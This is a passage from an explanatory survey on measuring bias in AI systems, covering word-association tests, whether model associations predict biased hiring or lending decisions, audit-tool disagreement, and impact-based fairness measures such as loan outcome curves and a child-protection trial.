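Many of these measures start with a list of words, which limits what they can detect. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took theirs from published psychology studies to avoid being accused of choosing convenient words. As a result, they tested the associations that American psychologists had already studied, using names such as Brad and Lakisha that signal race to Americans.

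*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert based in the United States may not think to test for caste, and so may overlook a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes a program that searches the word vectors for biases without a prepared list of stereotypes. The program found racial, gender, religious and age biases that largely agreed with human stereotypes. It still needed a list of names, which came from the US Social Security Administration.

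Lists of offensive words have a similar problem. People sometimes reclaim a slur and use it about themselves, and a filter that blocks the word will then silence the group it is supposed to protect. The gender bias score would need a new list for every language. In languages such as German, where many job titles have masculine and feminine forms, counting adjectives and traits would miss the most obvious signal.

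### What a score means to the people who use it

Few people who test AI systems professionally seem to rely on published measures. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems based on large language models, mostly at technology companies. The practitioners knew of many published tests and datasets, but no more than two people used the same one. Each had rejected at least one test because it did not suit their system. One, for instance, needed workplace scenarios but had found tests based on ordinary conversation.

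Many also doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Half were uneasy about public tests because a model may have been trained on the questions. Some gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix.

These interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and interviewed only one of them. They also think the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more likely to have had trouble with the tests.

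Practitioners also had difficulty interpreting the results. One described ending up with a number and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" A gender bias score of 0.5, a WEAT effect size of 0.5 and an α of 0.5 measure different things, so they can't be compared. Comparing two WEAT effect sizes can also mislead. If every association in the table of four names were a hundred times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large effect size means that the difference between the two sets of names is large relative to the spread of the associations, even if the difference itself is tiny.

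Effect sizes for models and people are also hard to compare. The human figure reflects variation among people, while the figure for word vectors reflects variation among words, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. In the career and family test, the effect size was 0.72 for the 38,797 people who completed it online and 1.81 for the vectors, but this does not mean that the vectors were two and a half times as biased.

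The developers of many current models do not let outsiders see the vectors. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) describes tests that need only the model's answers. In one, researchers give the model words such as "home" and "science" and ask it to assign each to Julia or Ben. A forced choice like this can exaggerate a bias, since a model that leans only slightly toward Ben for "science" may still choose Ben every time.

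Abramski and colleagues instead collect the words that people and models give in response to the same cues. They link the words into networks and simulate how strongly one word evokes another. Because the procedure is the same for people and models, their scores are on the same scale. The tested models' biases resembled people's in some respects and differed in others. Auditors can use the human scores as a benchmark, but a model could match them exactly and still repeat common stereotypes.

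## Whether biased associations lead to biased decisions

A model that associates a group with low status may also treat members of that group worse, since the association and the decision come from the same model. People often infer that it will, but the model may have better information to go on when it decides. A recruiter, for example, can know that most nurses are women and still judge a male nurse on his record. In the video interview experiment, voice recordings revealed gender almost perfectly, yet the model trained on them selected men and women at fairly similar rates.

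### Word vectors and the systems built on them

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) systematically tested whether biased associations lead to biased decisions. They knew of no work showing that lowering WEAT scores made language systems fairer, though many researchers had been lowering them for that purpose.

They trained a set of word vectors, measured its bias with WEAT, built a system that used the vectors, and compared the system's precision and true positive rate across groups. Then they altered the vectors to weaken or strengthen the stereotypes and repeated the measurements. They did this for hundreds of models in English and Spanish.

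One task was coreference resolution, or working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to connect "she" with the farmer. The other task was detecting hate speech, where the researchers checked, for example, whether a system was better at recognizing abuse aimed at men or at women.

No correlation held across all the tasks, languages and types of vector. The clearest was a moderate correlation in coreference, which appeared with only one of the two types of vector. For hate speech in English, the correlation with the gap in true positive rates was positive or negative depending on which of two methods was used to alter the vectors.

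Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measurements had covered different stereotypes. For instance, one of the WEAT word lists concerned mathematics and the arts, while the coreference sentences concerned jobs. They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors and also ran WEAT with words taken from each task's data. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the system's gender bias.

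| Task | Standard word lists | Word lists taken from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted bias well in coreference but still predicted it poorly in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a coreference system connects a job title with a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech. They also warn against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the system, since the coreference system performed noticeably better on stereotypical sentences even when the WEAT score was zero.

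*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar result for language models. An association measure correlated strongly with bias in a task, but the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets.

### Chilean surnames

Hiring decisions are less directly related to word associations than pronouns are. Researchers usually test them for bias by changing only the name on an application. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this method famous in 2004, when they sent employers fictitious résumés and found that callback rates differed substantially between names that suggested different races.

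*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) combined a name-swap test with an association test. In Santiago, Chile, certain surnames are concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods, so a surname can indicate class. The experiment used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames checked whether models were reacting to status or just to an unusual name.

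To measure association, Abdullah X gave each model only a surname and had it divide 100 probability points among universities or secondary schools of different status. The association score is the number of points the model assigned to high-status institutions.

In the test of decisions, the models scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence. The models saw each profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from the name. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts, giving 8,256 responses in total.

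Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. All eight gave more to elite surnames than to rare ones, so rarity does not explain the association. The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames on both tests. Decision effects are in standard deviations of the score, and a positive number favours elite surnames.

| Model | Association (points) | Effect on decisions | Equivalent to zero? |
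|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | No |

The last column reports an equivalence test. An experiment may find no significant effect because it was too small to detect one. Abdullah X therefore decided in advance to treat effects smaller than 0.10 standard deviations as negligible, and tested whether the data ruled out anything larger in either direction. The data did so for five models, but the estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell. Llama 4 Maverick showed a slight preference for elite surnames (p = 0.04), though its association was among the weakest.

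Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201 (p = 0.633). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 63% of the time.

Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in which association does predict treatment. The correlation would need to exceed 0.7 to be statistically significant. It also depends on the units. Abdullah X used the raw score differences, but the standardized effects in the table give a correlation of about −0.19. Since nearly all the decision effects are close to zero, the association scores have little variation to predict. A finer comparison of 80 combinations of model and surname pair also found almost no correlation (r = 0.065).

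Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association of any model, but its decisions were practically identical for elite and common surnames. Its association score would therefore have been a misleading basis for inferring class discrimination, at least for these tasks.

The surname may have been easy to ignore because every profile had plenty of relevant evidence. Abdullah X also removed the explicit weights for that evidence and found no significant difference between elite and common surnames after correcting for multiple comparisons. But a model judging a nearly empty file might rely more on the surname. Abdullah X planned to repeat the runs and test an English version, but cancelled both because the project had spent $7.10, over the $6.75 limit for going ahead.

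### Evidence that bias carries over

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Bias after Prompting*. They tested four models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B, on 3,160 coreference sentences about 40 occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this both from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations and from its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

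In every model, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94. In a separate question-answering task, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age bias and 0.69 for religious bias, but only 0.42 for nationality.

These correlations measure which occupations a model is more biased about, not how biased it is. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Something like this happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22% to 10%. The researchers also used the same measure and the same sentences both times, which makes the comparison clean. But the result only shows that a stereotype persists when one asks the question differently, not that it affects a decision about an applicant.

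None of the special prompts tested for removing the bias worked for every model. One method first replaces the gendered terms with neutral placeholders. It cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 28% to 6% and weakened the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 for Mistral and Falcon.

A more direct approach is to change a model's associations and see whether its decisions change too. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with three small models. They asked the models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". They then retrained the models to give the two answers nearly equal probabilities, and trained both the original and the altered models to predict employment, high income and credit risk from people's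 records, which included gender.

The table shows the results before and after the retraining, in percentage points. The association gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, and the other columns show the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions.

| Model | Association gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 56 → 6 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
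| Gemma 2 | 61 → 9 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 | 42 → 3 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The gaps in predictions and in error rates each narrowed in eight of the nine cases, which is unlikely to be chance if the cases are independent (p = 0.019). But the cases are not fully independent, because they share three models and three datasets, and the test counts improvements without considering their size. Retraining removed about 85% to 93% of the association gap, but on the income data the gap in predictions shrank by about one point out of more than 30. Most of that gap probably comes from the income records, which the models had learned to reproduce.

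The exception was Llama 3.1 on the credit data, where the gap more than doubled. The experiment by Arzaghi and colleagues suggests that associations can have some effect on decisions, which a correlation across models could not establish. They do not claim that a larger reduction in association always leads to fairer decisions.

### Tasks, metrics or models

The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement. When Katô and Miyao changed the word lists, the correlation rose from about zero to about 0.9, and Sivakumar and colleagues found high correlations when they used the same metric for associations and decisions. The task also matters, since matching the words did not help with hate speech.

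In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed decision tasks in which stereotypes would be easy to see. In one, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretary job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary job. On average, the eight models tested showed bias in the decisions for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Yet GPT-4 had shown little or no bias on three established benchmarks, including one with 70 yes-or-no decisions.

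Bai and colleagues followed psychological research suggesting that hidden biases show up more when people compare two candidates than when they assess each one separately. A model can give two equally good applicants the same score when it scores them one at a time, but when it must give one of them the better job, a stereotype may be enough to break the tie. This could explain why Abdullah X, whose models scored applicants separately, found so little bias.

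Bai and colleagues report that their association scores predicted these decisions better than older, vector-based measures did. However, they had written each decision task to match one of the associations, which should strengthen the link. Even so, larger models tended to have stronger associations but did not make more biased decisions.

It is harder to tell how much depends on the models. Abdullah X tested much newer models than Sivakumar and colleagues did, but with different tasks, so we can't separate the effect of the models from that of the tasks. Newer models often reason in writing before they answer, which may weaken the link between biased associations and biased decisions. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared association scores with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning lowers bias in some cases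 but not others. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, found that bias in five models' written reasoning was only moderately related to bias in their answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. When given unbiased reasoning, though, all five models gave less biased answers.

### Ten audit tools on ten models

If the result depends so much on the task, different audits of gender bias might give conflicting results about which models are biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten audit tools and ran them on the same ten models. The tools tested for gender bias about occupations in the models' answers, not in their internal vectors.

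Eight of the ten tools detected bias. With the other two, which ask about stereotypes directly, the models nearly always gave neutral answers such as "unknown" or "equal". Eight is a generous count because Guey and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, which gives a result above zero even if the scores are only random noise around zero. The evidence is stronger for the five tools that showed a clear bias in a consistent direction.

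To test whether the eight tools ranked the models alike, the researchers used Kendall's W. Each tool ranks the models from most to least biased, and one adds up the ranks that each model receives. If the tools agree, some models will have much higher totals than others. If they don't, the totals will be similar. For m tools and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Suppose three tools rank three models. If they all give the same ranking, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S = 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and W = (12 × 18) / (9 × 24) = 1. If each model comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0.

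For the eight tools, W was 0.07 across nine models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4 because it had refused to answer one tool's questions. When Guey and colleagues shuffled the rankings at random 20,000 times, W averaged 0.12, and 83% of the shuffles gave a W at least as high as the real one. With so few models, this rules out strong agreement between the tools but not weak agreement.

To test whether the tools disagreed only because the ten models were too similar to rank, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They also measured each tool's reliability by splitting its questions in half and checking whether both halves ranked the models alike. Adding the weaker models raised reliability from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas and from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, the researchers' own tool. But the tools still agreed with one another no better than chance,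 with a W of 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the tools probably measure different things. The control supports this, but not conclusively. Guey and colleagues did not run the two most reliable tools on the weaker models, and the results of a tool with a reliability of 0.22 could hardly agree with those of any other, even if both measured the same thing.

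The direction of the bias is better evidence that the tools measure different things. In this table, a positive score means the models favoured men or followed the stereotype, and a negative score means they favoured women.

| Tool | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person in its own words | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
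| OpinionQA | Answer a survey about the workplace | +0.19 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make a yes-or-no decision about one named person | 0.00 |
| Hiring | Choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with pairs of opposite statements | −0.38 |

The same models wrote stereotyped free-text descriptions but favoured women when they had to choose whom to hire. An auditor who predicted the hiring choices from the descriptions would have got the direction wrong. The contrast was even sharper for social class, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions although their descriptions still leaned toward class stereotypes. Age did not fit the pattern, since the hiring choices favoured younger candidates.

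These hiring choices also run counter to those Bai and colleagues observed two years earlier. Later training may have taught models to favour groups that often face discrimination, but the tasks also differed. Bai and colleagues had models assign two people to a high-status and a low-status job, whereas Guey and colleagues had them pick one of two people for the same job.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between men and women in any of the hiring decisions because it was given only their names. Guey and colleagues argue that auditors should report refusals separately. Counting a refusal as the least biased answer would reward a model for not responding, while excluding refusals, as they had to do for their ranking, removes a model for what may be the right behaviour.

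### What an association score can support

An association score describes a model's behaviour only on the test that produced it. The Chilean results show that Gemini 3.6 Flash connects certain surnames with prestigious schools when it has to guess from the surname alone, but not that it will favour people with those surnames or that it is less fair than a model with a lower score. A low score doesn't show that a model's decisions are unbiased either, since Llama 4 Maverick had a weak association but the largest standardized effect on decisions.

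A high score is still a reason to test the model's decisions. An employer could swap the names on realistic applications, including some with little information, then have the model score applicants separately and also choose between them. Choosing the fairer of two similar models would take more questions than most tools have. Guey and colleagues estimate that Marked Personas would need about 250 questions instead of 40 to reliably rank models as similar as the ones they compared.

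Stereotypes may also do harm when no decision is unfair. Abdullah X points out that associations could still matter in the text a model generates or in later interactions. For example, if an employer uses one model to score applicants and write job advertisements, the model might give men and women the same scores but describe every engineer in the advertisements as a man. According to Corvi and colleagues, text that entrenches a social hierarchy is harmful in itself, even if nobody loses a job because of it.

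People often ask these models for advice, which falls somewhere between describing a group and making decisions about its members. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the humanities to women and science to men. A woman who follows that suggestion does not apply for the science course, so an audit of its admissions will not include her.

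## Impact fairness: what a decision does to the people it concerns

The impact of a decision on a person is the difference between how things go for them after the decision and how things would have gone otherwise. The difference may be in income, health, credit score or anything else that matters to the person. An impact fairness measure averages this difference within each group and compares the averages.

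A selection rate counts every positive decision as equally good and every negative one as equally bad, so it doesn't measure impact. A loan helps a borrower who can repay it but may ruin one who can't. A job applicant with no other prospects may lose far more from a rejection than one with three other offers. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-See-Then-Design* that rejecting a qualified applicant can do more harm in disadvantaged groups, whose members often have fewer alternatives. Two groups can therefore have the same selection and error rates and still fare very differently.

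### Salary difference

The only impact measure that Fabris and colleagues found in hiring research is salary difference. The auditor matches each candidate to a vacancy, looks up the average wage for that job, and compares the groups:

salary difference = average wage of the jobs matched with group A − average wage of the jobs matched with group B.

It comes from *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), in which Rus, Luppes and colleagues used data from a Dutch recruitment business. They represented each CV and each vacancy by the average of its word vectors, then matched 10,000 CVs to the nearest of 23,501 vacancies. The CVs contained no names or contact details, but a classifier could still predict gender from their vectors with an AUC of 0.94.

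The researchers tried two ways of removing this information. The first replaced gendered words such as "she" and "man" with neutral ones. The second, adversarial training, used three neural networks. One rewrote the vectors, another used the new vectors to predict which industries the job seeker was interested in, and the third predicted gender from them. Training rewarded the first network when the industry predictions were right and the gender predictions were wrong.

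| Vectors | Women, per hour | Men, per hour | Gap per hour | Gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €25.28 | €26.09 | €0.81 | €1,680 |
| Gendered words replaced | €25.19 | €26.14 | €0.95 | €1,900 |
| Adversarial training | €27.06 | €27.15 | €0.09 | €180 |

After adversarial training, the gap in average wages was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.47), even though the AUC for guessing gender was still 0.82. But the gap between the median wages of men and women rose slightly, from €0.22 to €0.33 an hour. In education and research, women's matches paid €1.39 an hour more than men's before the training, and men's paid €1.41 more than women's after it.

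A system that matched everyone with a random vacancy would also have almost no salary difference, so it matters whether the new matches were good. Rus and colleagues had no data on the quality of the matches. In the related task of predicting people's preferred industries, the true positive rate fell from 37% to 21%. Average wages rose for both men and women although nobody's qualifications had changed, so some of the new matches may have been jobs the candidates could not get.

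Salary difference also falls short of measuring impact as defined above. Nobody in the experiment earned these wages, and a real job seeker would earn them only after seeing the recommendation, applying and getting the job. Even if the measure used the actual wages of people who got jobs, it would compare levels of pay, not changes. Suppose a woman moves from a job at €20 an hour to one at €25, and a man moves between two jobs that both pay €26. He now earns €1 an hour more than she does, but the new jobs raised her pay by €5 and left his unchanged.

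### Cost tables

A more general approach is to write down what each of the four results in the confusion matrix costs the person concerned. The average cost for a group is

average cost = sum over the four results of (share of the group with that result × its cost).

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use such tables to recover familiar fairness measures. Here are two of their tables, with averages for the 200 applications in the example:

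| Result | Every rejection costs 1 | Only rejecting a qualified person costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified and selected | 0 | 0 |
| Qualified and rejected | 1 | 1 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 1 | 0 |
| **Average cost, group A** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Average cost, group B** | 0.68 | 0.04 |

With the first set of costs, a group's average cost is its rejection rate. The groups' average costs differ by 0.18, which is also the gap in their selection rates, so equal average costs mean demographic parity.

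The second set gives only a variant of equal opportunity. The system rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but the average costs differ because each average covers the whole group and a larger share of group A is qualified and can be wrongly rejected. Dividing each average by the group's base rate gives 0.20 for both groups and recovers equal opportunity.

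Both measures assume that a rejection has the same cost for everyone. If a wrongful rejection had three times the cost for members of group B, their average in the last column would be 0.12, and group B would be worse off than group A. Costs can also be negative, for results that leave a person better off.

### The outcome curve

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether common fairness criteria actually help disadvantaged groups. Their main example is a bank that decides on loans using credit scores. Let ρ(x) be the chance that someone with score x repays. A borrower's score changes by c₊ after repayment and by c₋, a negative number, after default, so the expected change for a borrower with score x is

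Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) + c₋ · (1 − ρ(x)).

Rejected applicants keep the score they had. The average change for a group is therefore

Δμ = sum over scores of (share of the group with score x × share of those people who get a loan × Δ(x)).

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

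Imagine a group that consists of five equal parts with different chances of repaying. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group approved | Chance of repayment in the last fifth added | Expected change for each person in that fifth | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | +48 | +9.6 |
| 40% | 84% | +39 | +17.4 |
| 60% | 68% | +3 | +18.0 |
| 80% | 20% | −105 | −3.0 |
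| 100% | 8% | −132 | −29.4 |

Plotting the last column against the first gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. The curve rises while each additional borrower has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying, peaks when that chance reaches two-thirds, and then falls. The group's average score improves wherever the curve is above zero. The score stagnates where the curve crosses zero, at an approval rate of about 77% in this example, and declines at higher rates.

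If a default costs a profit-seeking bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. It would therefore approve 40% of this group, for an average gain of 17.4 points. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is always more cautious than the borrower's interests require, because it can lose the whole loan but gain only the interest. Under this assumption, a profit-seeking bank never lowers the group's average score, although it may approve too few people to reach the peak of the curve.

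A fairness criterion changes the share of the group that the bank approves, and so changes the group's average score. If the bank had to approve 60% of the group to match its approval rate elsewhere, the average gain would rise slightly, to 18 points. At 70% the group would still gain 7.5 points, but that is less than it would gain if the bank were unrestricted. At 80% its average score would fall.

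Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can each leave the disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off. Neither criterion is always better for that group. Requiring equal true positive rates can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other.

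They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and maximizing profit alone did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies lowered it. The loans and the changes in score were simulated from real scores and repayment rates.

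### The 200 applications as loans

Suppose the 200 applications are for loans, and "qualified" means that the applicant would repay. The system approves 50 people in group A, of whom 40 repay, and 32 in group B, of whom 16 repay. With the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150, these are the results, along with what would happen if the bank raised group B's approvals to 50 to achieve demographic parity:

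| | Group A, 50 approved | Group B, 32 approved | Group B, 50 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repay | 40 | 16 | 20 |
| Borrowers who default | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| Total change in scores | +1,500 | −1,200 | −3,000 |
| Average per borrower | +30 | −37.5 | −60 |
| Average over the whole group | +15 | −12 | −30 |

The last column shows the best case for the larger number of loans, because it assumes that the bank finds all four remaining applicants who would repay. The other 14 new borrowers default. The 18 extra loans lower the borrowers' scores by an average of 100 points, so closing the gap in selection rates makes group B's loss much worse.

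The system's error rates are the same for both groups, yet its loans help one and harm the other. The average change per borrower depends on precision:

average change per borrower = 75 × precision − 150 × (1 − precision).

This is positive only when precision is above two-thirds. Precision is 80% in group A but only 50% in group B, because group B has a lower base rate.

A profit-seeking bank of the kind Liu and colleagues describe would not have made these loans to group B if each borrower had only an even chance of repaying. The decline starts because the system was already lending too freely to group B, and demographic parity then adds to the decline.

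### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that default lowers a borrower's score twice as much as repayment raises it. If default and repayment each changed the score by 100 points, the original 32 loans would leave group B's average unchanged. The 18 extra loans would still lower it, because only four of those borrowers repay.

The calculation also treats rejection as harmless. Liu and colleagues note that applying for credit and being turned down can lower a score, but by much less than a default does. A rejected applicant may also have to borrow from a more expensive lender or give up a training course. In the example, the extra loans would be worthwhile for group B as a whole only if each rejection did at least as much harm as losing 100 points. That much harm seems unlikely from being refused a credit card, but not from being refused a loan that would have kept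 someone in their home.

A credit score is a narrow measure of how someone is doing because it leaves out what the borrower did with the money. A person who used the loan to buy a car, found work and later missed some payments may be better off despite a lower score. The average change in score also doesn't show the differences within the group, where 16 borrowers gained 75 points each and 16 lost 150 each.

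Finally, the bank must predict repayment correctly. If it underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay, it lends that group too little. Liu and colleagues show that a fairness criterion is then more likely to help, because some of the extra loans go to people who should have had them anyway.

If these quantities are known well enough, there is less need to rely on a selection rate at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank could choose the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In their model, this means lending more than a profit-seeking bank would, but not to people whom a loan would probably harm. (Their model covers a single round of lending, without repeated decisions or changes in how people behave.)

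### Measuring what a decision caused

Researchers can assume a loan's effect on a credit score in a simulation, but measuring that effect requires data on people months or years after the decision. The data must include people the system rejected, who often have no further contact with the decision maker.

Even complete follow-up data shows only what happened to each person, not what would have happened under a different decision. Besides dealing with selective labels, a bank therefore needs to know how its approved borrowers would have fared without a loan. If group A's scores would have risen by 5 points anyway, the loans caused only 10 of the 15 points in the table.

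Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, define fairness as an equal expected gain in qualifications for each group. They compare a policy with an imaginary one that gives everyone the negative decision, which helps separate the policy's effects from the effects of people's circumstances. The result depends on how accurately the causal model predicts how people in each group would change after either decision.

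Whether a decision appears to help or harm people also depends on the baseline. A lending policy may look beneficial compared with no lending at all, but harmful compared with the bank's previous policy.

It can be hard to show that a new system has changed decisions, let alone what happens to people afterwards. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where officials replaced a questionnaire for allocating housing support, which critics considered racially biased, with an algorithmic score. The new scores had a similar distribution across racial groups, and decisions came to follow them more closely. Yet the study found no evidence that racial gaps in who received services had narrowed. The researchers attributed this to a backup questionnaire used for people with poor data,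 and to group differences in factors that affect eligibility, such as chronic homelessness and veteran status. Who receives services is an outcome measure, so measuring impact would require finding out whether people were better housed as a result.

### A trial in child protection

Random assignment is the most reliable way to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used it in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services. A random draw determined whether the team could see a family's scores, but the team made the final decision either way.

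The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers linked the children's files to statewide hospital records so they would not lose track of families who moved to another county. They excluded the first 30 days because an investigation can itself lead to medical treatment.

Children whose teams could see the scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index that combined six kinds of hospital contact associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation stayed about the same, so an auditor looking only at that rate would have concluded that the tool made no difference. But the teams that could see the scores investigated different children, more of whom were at risk.

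The evidence about fairness is weaker. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others. With it, these gaps were about half as large, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Only about 170 of the children were recorded as Black, and a third of the sample had no recorded ethnicity. A trial large enough to detect an average benefit can still be too small to show how that benefit differs between groups.

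Child protection also shows why a selection rate can be hard to interpret. An investigation may rescue a child who is being abused, but it is an intrusion for a family that has done nothing wrong. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after accounting for risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often. Grimon and Mills used the hospital records to check whether fewer investigations had left these children in danger. They found no clear increase in harm, although the small sample could have hidden some.

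The trial measured the effect of giving social workers a tool, not of letting an algorithm decide. It also measured only the children's welfare, using hospital records that do not show how an investigation affected the parents.

### Whose welfare counts, and how

Once an auditor has an average impact for each group, they can turn the averages into a fairness measure in several ways. Gupta and colleagues focus on two. An egalitarian measure is based on the difference between the groups, and a smaller difference is better. A Rawlsian measure, named after John Rawls, depends only on how well the worst-off group is doing.

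In the loan example, the averages over each whole group are +15 for group A and −12 for group B. If the bank refused everyone, both would be zero. The egalitarian measure would be perfect and the worst-off group would gain 12 points, but group A would lose 15. If the bank refused only group B, the averages would be +15 for group A and 0 for group B. The Rawlsian measure would be the same as if the bank had refused everyone, but the egalitarian measure would be worse.

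Refusing all of group B would be open discrimination, and the 16 members who would have repaid would lose the chance to gain 75 points. So a good average impact isn't enough to justify a policy. People may also have a claim to fair treatment as individuals, whatever happens to their group's average.

The choice between the two measures also changes results on real lending data. In a simulation with the 2003 credit scores, Valdrighi and colleagues treated every rejection as equally harmful. Under both measures, giving more weight to fairness lowered the score that Black applicants needed for a loan. The Rawlsian measure left the cut-off for white applicants at around 600. At one setting, the egalitarian measure raised it to 700 and so levelled down again, closing part of the gap by rejecting more white applicants.

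On a German credit dataset, Gupta and colleagues found that a policy with separate thresholds for each group could do well on the Rawlsian measure while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum utility, which they based on expected profit. Eliminating the gap between groups left the lender with less than 75% of that maximum. They also found that the policies with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity were often poor choices when judged by their effects on the lender and borrowers.

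One recommendation is to work out which combinations of profit and fairness are possible before choosing a policy, so that lenders, borrowers and regulators can discuss the options. They would first have to agree on the cost table, but a bank and its customers may assign very different costs to a refused loan.

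## Impact over time: when decisions change the population

A lender that compares policies in this way uses records from before any of them took effect. Once it starts lending, its decisions change the applicants. In the loan example, the 32 loans to group B lower that group's average credit score by 12 points. If the same people apply again next year, a model retrained on the new records will rate group B as riskier, partly because of the bank's own loans. A cycle in which decisions change the data behind later decisions is called a feedback loop. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) uses "long-term fairness" to mean fairness that a system achieves and maintains over a period, not just in isolated decisions.

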